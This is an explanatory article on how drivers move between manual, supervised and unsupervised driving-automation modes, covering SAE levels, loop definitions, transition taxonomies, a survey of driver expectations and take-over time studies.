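# Mode transitions in driving automation: how drivers move between leaving the car alone, supervising it and driving it

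## What changes for the driver when a car changes mode?

Driving automation is hardware and software that does part or all of the driving for a sustained period. A car may offer more than one mode, and each mode determines which driving tasks the car does and which the driver keeps. In a supervised mode, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in when needed, without waiting for a prompt. In an unsupervised mode, the car also watches the road and the driver may look away, though in the main kind the driver must still resume driving when the car prompts them to. The mode and the driver's duties can change several times in one trip, for example when the driver presses a button or when the car reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

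Carmakers are bringing both supervised and unsupervised modes to market. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia) describes a supervised mode that drives through city streets from the start of a trip to its destination, as long as the driver pays attention, keeps both hands on the wheel and takes over when necessary. A companion feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways at up to 85 miles per hour. DeMattia likens it to General Motors' Super Cruise, whose drivers must still watch the road. General Motors plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road too, first in an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and later in its best-selling large models (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert,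 2026) reports that Volkswagen has begun testing an unsupervised mode in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars with it in 2027.

### Controlling the car and watching the road

The driver of an ordinary car does two jobs at once. Physical control means working the steering wheel and pedals, and monitoring means keeping track of what is around the car and what is about to happen. Engineers can automate either job without the other. A collision warning does only a little of the monitoring, whereas a supervised mode handles physical control and leaves most of the monitoring to the driver. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of labels such as "human in the loop", traces this separation to early writers on automation, who held that the two kinds of automation were quite independent. In practice, automated monitoring gives a person information, while automated action gives directives.

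The usual vocabulary for dividing these jobs comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016, published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, controlling speed, noticing and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. Choosing the destination and the route falls outside the task. The taxonomy assigns each driving automation feature to one of six levels, based on who does which part of the task and who acts as backup when the automation cannot continue. Four of these levels matter most for changes of mode.

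| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Backup | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (supervised) | Car | Driver, with limited help from the car | Driver | Driver |
| 3 (unsupervised) | Car | Car | Person in the driver's seat | "Fallback-ready user" |
| 4 (unsupervised) | Car | Car | Car | Passenger |

The remaining two levels are Level 1, which automates either steering or speed but not both, and Level 5, which is like Level 4 but has no limits on where or when it works.

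At Level 2 the automation recognises only some objects and events, and the driver has to handle the rest. SAE International defines supervising as monitoring what the automation is doing, correcting it when it acts wrongly and doing whatever it leaves undone. For example, a driver who notices that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes, is supervising. Supervising does not require staring at the road constantly, since people who drive without any automation also glance away to read a sign or tune the radio.

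At Level 3 the car does the entire driving task. The driver doesn't have to monitor it but must be receptive to a take-over request, a signal to resume driving. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can notice without watching it. Its one-page chart for the public (2021) states the duty as "When the feature requests, you must drive." The car must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request to give the driver time to respond. Some duties remain even without a request. The driver should feel and respond to a burst front tyre that pulls the car hard to the left, but isn't expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

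At Level 4 the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. A car with a Level 4 motorway mode may alert the passenger that the motorway is about to end, but if the passenger sleeps through the alert, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping in as safe a place as it can reach. Some Level 3 cars can do the same when, for example, there is a clear hard shoulder beside them. They remain at Level 3 because they cannot do it in every case and otherwise depend on a human.

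Each of these modes has an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its maker designed it for, such as low-speed motorway traffic in fair weather with clear lane markings. Level 3 and 4 features detect the limits of their domain and do not operate beyond them. SAE International does not assume this of Level 2 features, so in a supervised mode the driver may have to judge whether conditions still suit the automation. A car often reaches the edge of its domain gradually. A Level 3 car that needs visible lane markings may cross a short worn stretch by following the car ahead or consulting its map, then issue a take-over request when the markings disappear again for longer.

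One car can have several of these features, such as Level 2 assistance for the highway, a Level 3 mode for traffic jams and Level 4 parking, which the driver uses one after another. The level therefore applies to the active feature, not the whole car. The standard allows nothing between levels, so the person in the driver's seat either has the duty to watch or does not. A member of the team behind the standard told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, "There are no in-betweens!" when asked about the marketing term "Level 2-Plus".

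### In, on and out of the loop

The levels describe how a maker has divided the work between car and driver, but not what is going on in the driver's head. To describe that, researchers borrowed the word "loop" from control engineering, where it means a cycle of sensing, acting and sensing the result. One of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" for people is in a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, in which a computer could direct the planes and leave the human controller out. Experiments over the next two decades suggested that pilots who had handed manual control to the automation were slower to notice a change in how the aircraft handled, and recovered from it less well, than pilots who had stayed in the loop by flying manually.

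Much of the later work explains this drawback through situation awareness. In a widely used 1995 definition, the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen in the near future. A driver with good situation awareness sees brake lights three cars ahead, takes them for the tail of a queue and expects the car in front to slow. In an experiment published the same year, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The experimenters attributed the loss of awareness to lapses of vigilance, complacency, poorer feedback and the change from actively working on information to passively receiving it.

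Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, counted supervisory monitoring itself as a form of out-of-the-loop performance. By that definition, a pilot using an autopilot is out of the loop whether they are watching it with full attention or have stopped watching. This is too coarse for a car with both supervised and unsupervised modes, because it would put drivers in both modes in the same class, and a change between the modes would appear to change nothing.

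Other writers on cars used the phrase for drivers with their hands off the wheel, for distracted drivers, or for daydreaming ones. A working group of human-factors specialists from Europe, North America and Japan, with members from universities and from carmakers, published a common definition in 2019. The members found at the outset that they disagreed among themselves about what "the loop" was. Their starting point was a picture of driving as three control loops, one inside another:

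- The innermost loop is moment-to-moment control. Within milliseconds to seconds the driver steers, brakes and accelerates to hold the lane and the distance to the car ahead.
- The middle loop is manoeuvres. Over seconds to minutes the driver notices events, changes lanes and gets through junctions.
- The outermost loop is navigation, in which the driver chooses a destination and finds the way over minutes to hours.

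The loops depend on one another. The navigation choice to take an exit two kilometres ahead affects when the driver changes lanes, and the lane change determines how the driver steers. The time scales also vary with the road and traffic, so a driver detects and responds to events almost continuously on a mountain road or in stop-and-go traffic, but only occasionally on an empty straight road. SAE International uses a very similar model to distinguish its levels of automation. Level 2 automates the innermost loop with only a limited ability to detect events, Level 3 and above automate both inner loops, and the human normally still decides where to go.

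On this basis the working group defined three states of a driver:

- **In the loop:** physically controlling the car and monitoring the driving situation.
- **On the loop:** not physically controlling the car, but monitoring the driving situation.
- **Out of the loop:** not monitoring the driving situation, whether or not the driver is physically controlling the car.

The "driving situation" includes the automation's state and actions as well as the traffic. A driver who is wrong about which mode is active (mode confusion) does not meet all the requirements for being on the loop, even if they keep track of every car on the road.

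Under the last definition, a driver can hold the wheel, keep the car in its lane and still be out of the loop. In manual driving, steering and monitoring usually support each other. The driver looks far ahead to see where the road goes, looks nearer to place the car, moves the wheel, and feels the result through the hands and the seat. But experienced drivers do much of this without thinking, and they can keep steering for a while after they stop monitoring. Someone who reads a text message while driving a car with no automation on a straight motorway is out of the loop in this sense. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel therefore gives poor evidence of monitoring, and a driver with both hands in the lap may be following the traffic closely.

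The working group treated the three states as regions on a continuum, partly because some cars steer themselves while passing forces back through the wheel. A driver whose hands rest on the wheel of such a car is still partly coupled to the steering and belongs somewhere between "in" and "on" the loop. The mental effort of monitoring also varies from moment to moment. It takes conscious effort on an unfamiliar road in heavy traffic and very little on a familiar empty one. A driver can therefore be on the loop without concentrating hard, and can slip out of the loop gradually.

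This is compatible with SAE International's distinct levels, because those levels classify designs, while the continuum describes people. The difference matters when the mode changes, because the car can switch in an instant but the driver needs time to move along the continuum.

*Humanwashing* objects that describing a human as in, on or next to "the loop" conveys little about who is controlling or overseeing what. It also objects that the word mixes a control loop with an information loop, as in keeping a colleague "in the loop". The objection is sound against the labels alone, but weaker against the 2019 definitions, which state separately whether the driver has physical control and whether the driver is monitoring. Those definitions would mean the same without the word "loop".

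### The role the maker intends and what the driver does

The maker's design determines the level of automation, and no test can establish it by observing the car or its driver. SAE International gives the example of a person who has improperly fallen asleep in a Level 3 car. That person can no longer respond to a take-over request but is still the fallback-ready user, because the design assigns that role. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which it has since marked for revision. That text gives the example of a driver who neglects their role by not watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on, but who still has that role.

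The working group based its account on the same distinction between how a feature should be used and how drivers use it. Makers have a right and a duty to specify the proper use, including whether the driver must monitor. Human-factors researchers then investigate whether drivers follow that specification on the road, and if not, why. The driver may be the cause, but the group also listed unclear manuals, misleading marketing and designs that encourage misuse.

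Whether being out of the loop is a fault depends on the car's mode. A driver who reads a book is misusing the car in a supervised mode but doing what the maker allows in an unsupervised one, where watching the road is more than the maker asks. So a camera in a supervised mode should help to establish that the driver is attending to the road, whereas in a Level 3 mode it needs to confirm only that the driver is present, awake and able to perceive an alert.

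The group also concluded that if the maker's design requires no supervision and the automation then causes a collision, this is a failure of the automation and not a human-factors problem. Moving into and out of a supervised mode is still a human-factors problem. The group conceded that practice might differ from the design at Level 3, where a driver who is permitted to look away and be out of the loop might still have to stay partly on the loop to respond to a request in time.

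### When a duty to watch begins

An unsupervised mode is designed to let the driver stop monitoring the road. Suppose a car is driving itself at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam while its driver answers email. The traffic clears, the speed rises beyond what the Level 3 mode can handle, and the car continues in a Level 2 mode. The driver is now responsible for monitoring but knows nothing about the traffic that has built up around the car in the meantime.

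Very little else changes when a car moves from an unsupervised to a supervised mode. In both modes the car steers, brakes and accelerates, and the driver's hands and feet may have nothing to do. When a car hands back the steering, the driver can feel the change as soon as the wheel needs attention, but a change from an unsupervised to a supervised mode may offer no such cue. SAE International's slides on its levels show the Level 3 driver interacting only with the vehicle and responding to its requests. In a supervised mode, the driver must also monitor the world outside, while the car goes on moving as before.

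The working group claimed that when a car changes mode, the driver benefits most if the state of the automation is easy to observe and understand, so that it is clear when the driver's role moves from out of the loop to on the loop. It also claimed that the speed of this shift depends on how quickly the information that the driver has to process is changing.

Both claims are plausible, but the group did not test them. Its paper reports discussions and a review of earlier literature. The definition itself supports the first claim, since a driver who does not know the automation's state is not monitoring the whole driving situation. The second rests on research, going back to the 1960s, into how often drivers need to look at the road. They must look more often when information changes faster, as it does at higher speed, in denser traffic, on bends and in narrow lanes. That research concerns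 how people maintain control of a car, so applying it to a driver who has just looked up from an email is an extrapolation. A busy road might draw the driver's attention back sooner, or it might leave more to catch up on, and the group did not say which effect would be stronger. It called for further studies, including on whether drivers can move safely straight from out of the loop to in the loop, without a period on the loop in between.

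### A driver who looks without understanding

The definitions are easy to apply to a driver who is asleep or steering attentively through a junction, but harder to apply to one who looks at the road without taking it in. People can fail to act on a hazard even with their eyes on the road. Suppose our driver puts the email away when the mode changes and faces forward. A van two cars ahead is braking. The driver is looking at the van, but either has not noticed that the gap is closing or has noticed and assumes that the car will deal with it.

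This driver looks the same as one who is on the loop, but is out of the loop or at best a short way along the continuum from it. The working group held that adequate monitoring requires a driver to understand how the situation will develop, as well as attend to the road. In the terms of situation awareness, this driver has some of the perception but lacks the comprehension or the projection.

The answer is consistent, but it makes the driver's state hard to detect. Researchers have mostly measured monitoring by tracking the eyes, since that is the easiest method, and eye tracking would record this driver as monitoring. There is no equally easy way to measure understanding. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, 2025) describes measuring situation awareness in real time and in real-world situations as challenging, although a car that could do so might adapt its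 behaviour to what its driver had understood.

The working group also suggested that researchers may assume a driver is out of the loop if the driver reacts to an impending collision later or less effectively than in manual driving. Used alone, this test is close to circular. The group wanted to separate being out of the loop from its consequences, but the test infers the state from one of those consequences. If a slow reaction shows that a driver was out of the loop, being out of the loop cannot also explain the slow reaction. To avoid this problem, an experiment needs to measure what the driver understood before having to respond to the hazard, for example by pausing a simulator drive to ask about the surrounding traffic. Nobody can pause traffic on a public road to ask, and a car that has just changed to a supervised mode can check where its driver is looking much more easily than what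 the driver has understood.

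## How does a car move between modes during a trip?

When a car changes mode, steering, speed control and watching the road can pass between the car and the driver separately. For example, a driver can look up from an email and start following the traffic while the car keeps steering, or the car can stop steering while the driver is still reading. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) uses this separation to classify transitions. Control transitions change who steers or controls the speed, and monitoring transitions change how closely the driver watches the road.

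### Driving states

The classification first lists the states that a car and its driver can be in together. In State 1 the driver does everything. In State 2 the car controls either the speed (2.1) or the steering (2.2), and the driver does the rest. In States 3, 4 and 5 the car controls both, and the states differ only in how much the driver monitors. Lu and colleagues represent monitoring by a number, alpha, which runs from 0 for a driver who is asleep to 1 for a driver who is fully aware of what is going on. Alpha is 1 in State 3, between 0 and 1 in State 4, and 0 in State 5. Moving among these three states is a monitoring transition. Moving from State 5 to State 1 is a control transition that also requires alpha to rise from 0 to 1.

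In the doctoral thesis *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, which includes the framework, Lu (2020) stresses that these states, unlike SAE International's levels, describe actual behaviour. Two people may use the same Level 2 feature while one watches the road (State 3) and the other glances up now and then (State 4). In this framework, a change from Level 3 to Level 2 requires a monitoring transition, which only the driver can make.

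### Six types of control transition

Control transitions are classified by who starts them, who is in control afterwards, and whether they are mandatory. A transition is optional if the driver prefers it, and mandatory if a rule or an inability to drive forces it. Two options for each criterion would give eight types, but there are only six because automation follows programmed rules and has no preferences, so any transition it starts counts as mandatory.

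| Who starts it | Who is in control afterwards | Optional or mandatory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | On a quiet road, the driver switches off adaptive cruise control because they feel like driving. |
| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | The car drifts towards a barrier without any warning, and the driver grabs the wheel. |
| Driver | Car | Optional | The driver switches on adaptive cruise control on an open motorway. |
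| Driver | Car | Mandatory | The driver feels the start of a heart attack and hands over to the car. |
| Car | Driver | Mandatory | The car cannot handle the roadworks ahead and issues a take-over request. |
| Car | Car | Mandatory | The driver has not reacted to a stationary lorry, so the car brakes by itself. |

If the car merely suggests switching on a mode and the driver agrees, the driver has started the transition.

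Lu and colleagues call a transition active when whoever starts it also ends up in control. That party is usually ready to take over. In a passive transition, one party hands control to the other, who may not be ready. A take-over request starts a passive transition. Some traffic-jam assistants also start one by switching off when the driver's hands have been away from the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the maker, which leaves the steering to a driver who has shown no sign of being ready for it.

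The classification covers only successful transitions, so a driver who sleeps through a take-over request has not made one. The classification also leaves out urgency, because Lu and colleagues found no clear line between emergency and routine handovers. These omissions keep it simple but exclude much of what makes handovers dangerous.

### One motorway trip

According to BMW's *Road to autonomous driving*, the 7 Series was the first car in the world with approval for both a Level 2 and a Level 3 mode. Its supervised motorway mode works at up to 130 km/h, and its unsupervised mode, meant for situations such as traffic jams, works at up to 60 km/h. Higher limits may follow. An analyst quoted in *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) expects a group of companies to aim for launches at highway speeds around 2028.

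This section uses a hypothetical car with BMW's speed limits and the controls of a Mercedes-Benz S-Class. The *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), Mercedes-Benz's manual for a Level 3 mode, describes those controls in detail. The letters in the diagram mark the changes that can happen on one trip.

```
              A                     B
  MANUAL ----------> SUPERVISED ----------> UNSUPERVISED
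         <----------            <----------
            D, E                    C
     ^                                        |     |
     |                   F                    |     | G
     +----------------------------------------+     v

EMERGENCY STOP
```

| Change | Trigger | What the car does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Manual to supervised | The driver switches on the assistance | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and step in unprompted |
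| B. Supervised to unsupervised | The driver presses a steering-wheel button in slow traffic | Checks the conditions, then also watches the road | Supervise until the mode is active, then stay ready for a request |
| C. Unsupervised to supervised | The driver presses the button with assistance preselected | Goes on steering and controlling speed | Start watching the road at once |
| D. Supervised to manual, by the driver | The driver brakes or switches off the assistance | Ends the assistance | Steer and control speed |
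| E. Supervised to manual, silently | Conditions change, or a sensor fails | Ends the assistance without a take-over request | Notice, then steer and control speed |
| F. Unsupervised to manual | The operational design domain ends, a sensor fails, or the driver steers, brakes or accelerates firmly | Issues a take-over request, or switches off at once if the driver has intervened | Look at the road, hold the wheel and drive |
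| G. Unsupervised to emergency stop | The driver does not respond within ten seconds | Switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill | Take control, which cancels the stop |

The driver joins the motorway, switches on the assistance at 110 km/h and watches the road. When traffic slows to a crawl, white lamps on two steering-wheel buttons show that the unsupervised mode is available, and the driver presses one. For a few seconds the car checks, among other things, that its camera can see both of the driver's eyes and that the gap to the car ahead is neither too short nor too long. The driver remains responsible until the status lights glow a steady turquoise, so reaching for a phone right after pressing the button would mean neglecting a mode that still needs supervision. If the conditions are not met in time, the lights pulse red, a tone sounds and the car returns to the earlier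 assistance, which the driver must supervise.

This time the mode starts, and the driver answers email. When the jam thins, the driver presses the button again. Because they had preselected distance assistance and left steering assistance on, the car switches to the supervised mode, and the driver must watch the road again. A maker could also have the car make this change by itself when the speed passes 60 km/h. In either case the car steers throughout, so the change is not a control transition, and none of the six types covers it.

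Later the rain gets heavier and the supervised mode switches off. Volvo Cars' *Deactivating Pilot Assist* warns owners that Pilot Assist, a supervised mode, may deactivate automatically when driving conditions change. The deactivation is silent if the car gives only a slight cue, such as a changed symbol on a display. On a straight stretch the car may stay in its lane for a moment with nobody steering. Lu and colleagues recognised that this could happen but left it off their list of states, because neither the car nor the driver is performing the task.

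In the next jam the driver uses the unsupervised mode again, and the car approaches roadworks. If the car detects in advance that the mode will have to end, the status lights turn yellow and the display counts down the remaining distance. An approaching ambulance, a pedestrian near the lane or a dirty sensor may trigger a take-over request without this advance warning. When the request comes, the lights pulse red, a tone sounds, and a message tells the driver to take full control. If the driver doesn't respond, the tones speed up and the seat belt tightens. After at most ten seconds the car brakes briefly as a last warning, then comes to a stop, unlocks its doors and, if possible, calls for help.

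The car may also fail to issue a request. Mercedes-Benz warns that in rare cases the mode may not react to contact from another road user and so may not prompt the person in the driver's seat. That person, who may be watching a video because the mode allows it, must then start a mandatory transition without a prompt.

### Why the landing mode matters

When a driver touches the brake to slow down, the car's software must also either keep automated steering on or switch it off. The rules that determine which functions stay on after each intervention are called the car's mode transition logic. A driver who guesses these rules wrong may think the car is still steering when it is not, which leaves nobody steering. They may also think that swerving around a piece of debris has switched off the speed control, and be surprised when the car accelerates back to its set speed.

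On the S-Class, the same button press leads to manual driving or to supervised assistance, depending on what the driver selected beforehand. Mercedes-Benz tells drivers to pay special attention to the status indicators at this point, so a driver who has just looked up from the central screen has to read another display to learn whether they are driving or supervising.

The effect of moving the steering wheel is even less clear, because it either switches off the unsupervised mode or triggers a take-over request, depending on how and how much the wheel moves. Mercedes-Benz returns responsibility to the driver as soon as they steer, brake or accelerate. So after a small nudge, the driver may already be responsible while the car is still driving. This can happen by accident, which is why the manual warns drivers not to move the wheel unintentionally. Regulators have their own rules on when an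 override counts.

### What drivers expect

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, surveyed drivers online between December 2022 and February 2023. Removing incomplete and hurried answers left 838 respondents, 400 of them in the United States and 301 in the United Kingdom. About half had used adaptive cruise control, and 229 had also used lane-keeping assistance. The survey described a driver pressing the brake, turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator, first in a Level 2 mode and then in a Level 3 mode. For Level 3, it also described a take-over request. Respondents said who would mainly control steering, distance and speed afterwards. The table gives the percentage who answered "the driver".

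| Intervention | Level 2: steering | Level 2: distance | Level 2: speed | Level 3: steering | Level 3: distance | Level 3: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | 76.9 | 84.8 | 87.4 | 51.9 | 74.1 | 82.8 |
| Steering wheel | 93.9 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 85.4 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Accelerator | 44.4 | 73.0 | 86.4 | 40.8 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Take-over request | – | – | – | over 90 | over 90 | over 90 |

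Most respondents expected to take over whichever function they had touched, but they disagreed about the others. After turning the wheel, slightly under half thought they would also have to control speed and distance. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know".

At Level 3, people expected the car to keep doing more of the driving than at Level 2, especially the steering after they braked. In the Level 2 scenarios, more than 99% said they would keep their hands on the wheel, but at Level 3, 34% would not after braking and 40% would not after pressing the accelerator. Even after turning the wheel, 23% would not keep their hands on it, although only about 15% thought the car would be steering. Some respondents must therefore have expected to steer without holding the wheel, which suggests that they were guessing or had misread the question.

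Two of the researchers compared these expectations with the owner's manuals of nine cars from different brands, dating from 2021 to 2023. All nine cars switch off speed and distance control when the driver brakes, as most respondents expected. Only five also switch off steering assistance, although 77% of respondents expected to be steering themselves after braking. When the driver turns the wheel, all nine keep controlling speed and distance, so the roughly half of respondents who expected to take over those tasks were wrong about every car. Only five of the nine switch off steering assistance when the driver turns the wheel. About half of the brands end speed and distance control when the driver presses the accelerator, but only if the driver holds it down for a long time.

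The survey's wording partly explains the mismatch. Many lane-keeping systems only help the driver to steer, so a person could correctly say that the driver is "mainly" steering while the assistance is still on. The survey's introduction also told respondents that certain actions "may disengage" the automation, and then described it as being turned off. This probably pushed answers towards "the driver", so the survey may understate how often people expect the car to carry on. Few respondents had any experience of Level 3, and nobody saw a dashboard or felt a car respond. The survey therefore measured what people assume before a car gives them any cues, and its figures can't be used to estimate how often drivers make mistakes on the road.

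They do show that no single rule would feel natural to everyone. Kim and colleagues propose that makers use consistent logic, and that a take-over request should always lead to manual driving with the automated features off. Over 90% of respondents expected that outcome. The disadvantage is that a driver who has just looked up must take on every task at once. Some designs instead issue a monitoring request first. Drivers also differed in how they would answer a take-over request. When they could choose more than one response, 73% said they would put their hands on the wheel, 55% would brake, 46% would turn the wheel and 34% would press a button. In the S-Class, the driver must both hold the wheel and either steer, brake, accelerate or press a button.

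### Choosing a mode from a forecast

*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) proposes that the car forecast the next few seconds and compare the modes before it hands over control, rather than follow fixed logic that ties each trigger to an outcome. The car has an autonomous mode, a manual mode and an emergency mode that stops it as fast as is safe. Every half-second or so, it forecasts three things for, for example, the next ten intervals: whether it will still be inside its operational design domain, what will be on the road, and whether the driver will be attentive. It infers the driver's state from signs such as blinking and gaze.

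The software then gives each mode a score, its expected utility:

ψ(d) = ∫∫ u(d, z, Y, θ, g) p(Y, θ | D) dY dθ

Here d is the mode, z the planned path, Y the future road conditions, θ the future state of the driver, g the latest check of the operational design domain and D all the data so far. The function u assigns a value to each possible outcome based on safety, comfort and travel time, and p is the probability of those road conditions and that driver state. The score is the average value over possible futures, weighted by their probability.

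If the probability that the car will leave its domain passes a threshold, the autonomous mode has to end. The car issues a take-over request if manual driving has the higher score. If the autonomous mode still scores higher, the driver is likely to drive badly, so the car makes an emergency stop. After a handover, the software compares the driver's performance with the forecast and can still trigger the emergency mode if the driver does badly. When a driver asks for the autonomous mode, the software first checks that the car will stay within its domain.

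The researchers tested a simplified version on a simulated one-lane road with rocks and puddles. The scoring deducted 100 points for a collision and 10 for a skid, and added fractions of a point for faster progress and time in the autonomous mode. An attentive driver took one time step to respond to a request, and a distracted driver took three. The car kept control if the estimated probability of distraction was above 0.9. If the probability was between 0.5 and 0.9, the car sounded a warning but still handed over control.

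In 1,000 simulated trips, the car spent most of its time in the autonomous mode, and every crash happened in manual mode with a distracted driver. This result follows largely from the set-up, though Ríos Insua and colleagues attribute the crashes to human error. The simulated car detected every rock three cells ahead and moved at most three cells at a time, while an attentive driver saw five cells ahead and moved at most four. Only a distracted driver, who saw two cells ahead and reacted late, was likely to hit anything. In a second run, the car issued requests less readily and took control back sooner, which led to fewer crashes and skids because people spent less time driving.

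The simulation is more useful as an illustration of what the researchers call a fundamental dilemma. The car issues a take-over request because it predicts danger, but handing control to a distracted driver in a dangerous situation may be worse than keeping control beyond the car's limits. Calculating expected utility is one way to decide, but the result depends on the values and thresholds that the designers choose, and the researchers set theirs by hand.

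The proposal also has no supervised mode. Adding one would require the software to predict whether a driver who had been looking away would start watching the road while the car kept steering. The proposal would also conflict with the consistency that Kim and colleagues recommend, because on stretches of road that look identical to the driver, the car could request a take-over one day and make an emergency stop another day, depending on how often the driver had blinked.

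## How long does a driver need to get back on the loop?

A driver's response to a take-over request has several parts, which finish at different times. The driver looks up, puts down whatever they were holding, takes the wheel, finds the pedals and then steers or brakes. It can take much longer before the driver is keeping the car steady in its lane and knows what the surrounding traffic is doing. The simulation by Ríos Insua and colleagues treated the whole response as a single delay.

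*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) divides the driver's response to a take-over request into two phases. In the first, the driver prepares to drive, for example by putting their hands on the wheel. In the second, they intervene and then stabilise the car. Most experiments have measured only the take-over time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. This covers only the preparation phase, so it does not measure how well the driver drives afterwards or what they know about the traffic.

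### Eyes, hands and feet

Drivers make their first movements soon after a request to take over. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Lu summarises, drivers received the request five or seven seconds before they would have hit a stationary object. On average, they looked away from their other task after about 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time drivers need to get into position varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Drivers may therefore be holding the wheel before they have decided how to respond.

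In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) recorded the whole takeover sequence in traffic on public roads. Thirty people spent about an hour in a Wizard-of-Oz car, in which a hidden human driver plays the part of the automation. They could do what they liked while the car drove. Four times, after five or six minutes of automation, they received a request to take over. Everyone switched the automation off within ten seconds, but the order of their actions varied. After 72% of the requests, drivers looked first at the instrument display, where the request had appeared. About 5% switched the automation off without having looked at the road ahead.

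Within ten seconds every driver had a foot on the accelerator, but drivers put a foot on the brake after only 7% of the requests. The traffic didn't require braking, so this wasn't a mistake, but it means that a driver can be ready to keep driving without being ready to stop. Drivers who were looking at a phone or another item when the request came generally completed every step later than drivers who were already looking at the road.

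### What an average take-over time hides

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 mean or median take-over times from 129 studies, almost all of them done in driving simulators. They averaged 2.72 seconds. The studies covered both supervised and unsupervised modes, and some timed the response to a hazard instead of a take-over request. All participants started with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals.

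The researchers studied what affects take-over time by comparing pairs of conditions within experiments, looking for correlations across experiments, and combining both approaches in a statistical model. All three analyses produced the same results. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the experiment, and when the request included a sound or a vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a task they had to look at. Age had no consistent effect.

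Results vary widely between experiments. In one, drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign did so after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers took back control 19.8 seconds after a 60-second countdown began. The slower drivers may have been just as capable, but they had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future research distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

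The experimenter usually sets the time budget, and this choice affects the result. Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 studies in 2017, and Zhang and colleagues quote their averages for the four most common budgets:

| Time budget | Mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, so if they are given seven seconds and respond after three, that doesn't show they need three seconds.

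Eriksson and Stanton also studied take-overs without time pressure, in which drivers chose when to respond to the request. Pampel, Large and colleagues report in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* that, in this experiment, drivers who had been reading responded more slowly than those who had not, but that reading did not significantly affect how steadily they steered afterwards. According to Pipkorn, the longest take-over time in Eriksson and Stanton's work and the meta-analysis was 23.8 seconds.

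Average response times also give little indication of how long the slowest drivers take. Most people respond fairly soon, but a minority take much longer, which gives the distribution a long tail. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than the average would need 8 seconds, and the long tail makes such drivers more common than they would be in a symmetrical distribution. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation rises with the mean, so conditions that slow the average driver also widen the differences between drivers. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, caution that collisions are outliers in this distribution, so the average is least informative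 about the drivers most likely to crash.

Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs in real cars reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. They conclude that simulator times can differ substantially from times in real cars. But manufacturers' records and laboratory experiments also differ in who is driving and why, so the simulator may not be the only cause. Their review did not recalculate the average take-over time because they considered the existing meta-analyses rigorous enough, including a 2022 one by Weaver and DeLucia on how well drivers take over.

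### Gaze and steering take longer to settle

Merat and colleagues (2014) followed simulator drivers for a minute after each take-over. One version of the automation handed over every six minutes, and the other did so when a driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. Pipkorn reports that with handovers at fixed intervals, drivers looked at the centre of the road about 70% of the time between five and ten seconds after the automation ended, and stayed near that level. Drivers who had been looking away started at 58% and reached 80% after 15 to 20 seconds. Steering took longer to recover, and Pampel and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that drivers may need up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car, and less when they expect the handover.

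For up to 15 seconds after the request, Pipkorn's drivers on public roads looked at the road less than they did in manual driving. All of them had switched the automation off within ten seconds, so for a time they were responsible for driving but still looking at the road less than usual. The request may have contributed, because it appeared in the instrument display and drew their eyes there.

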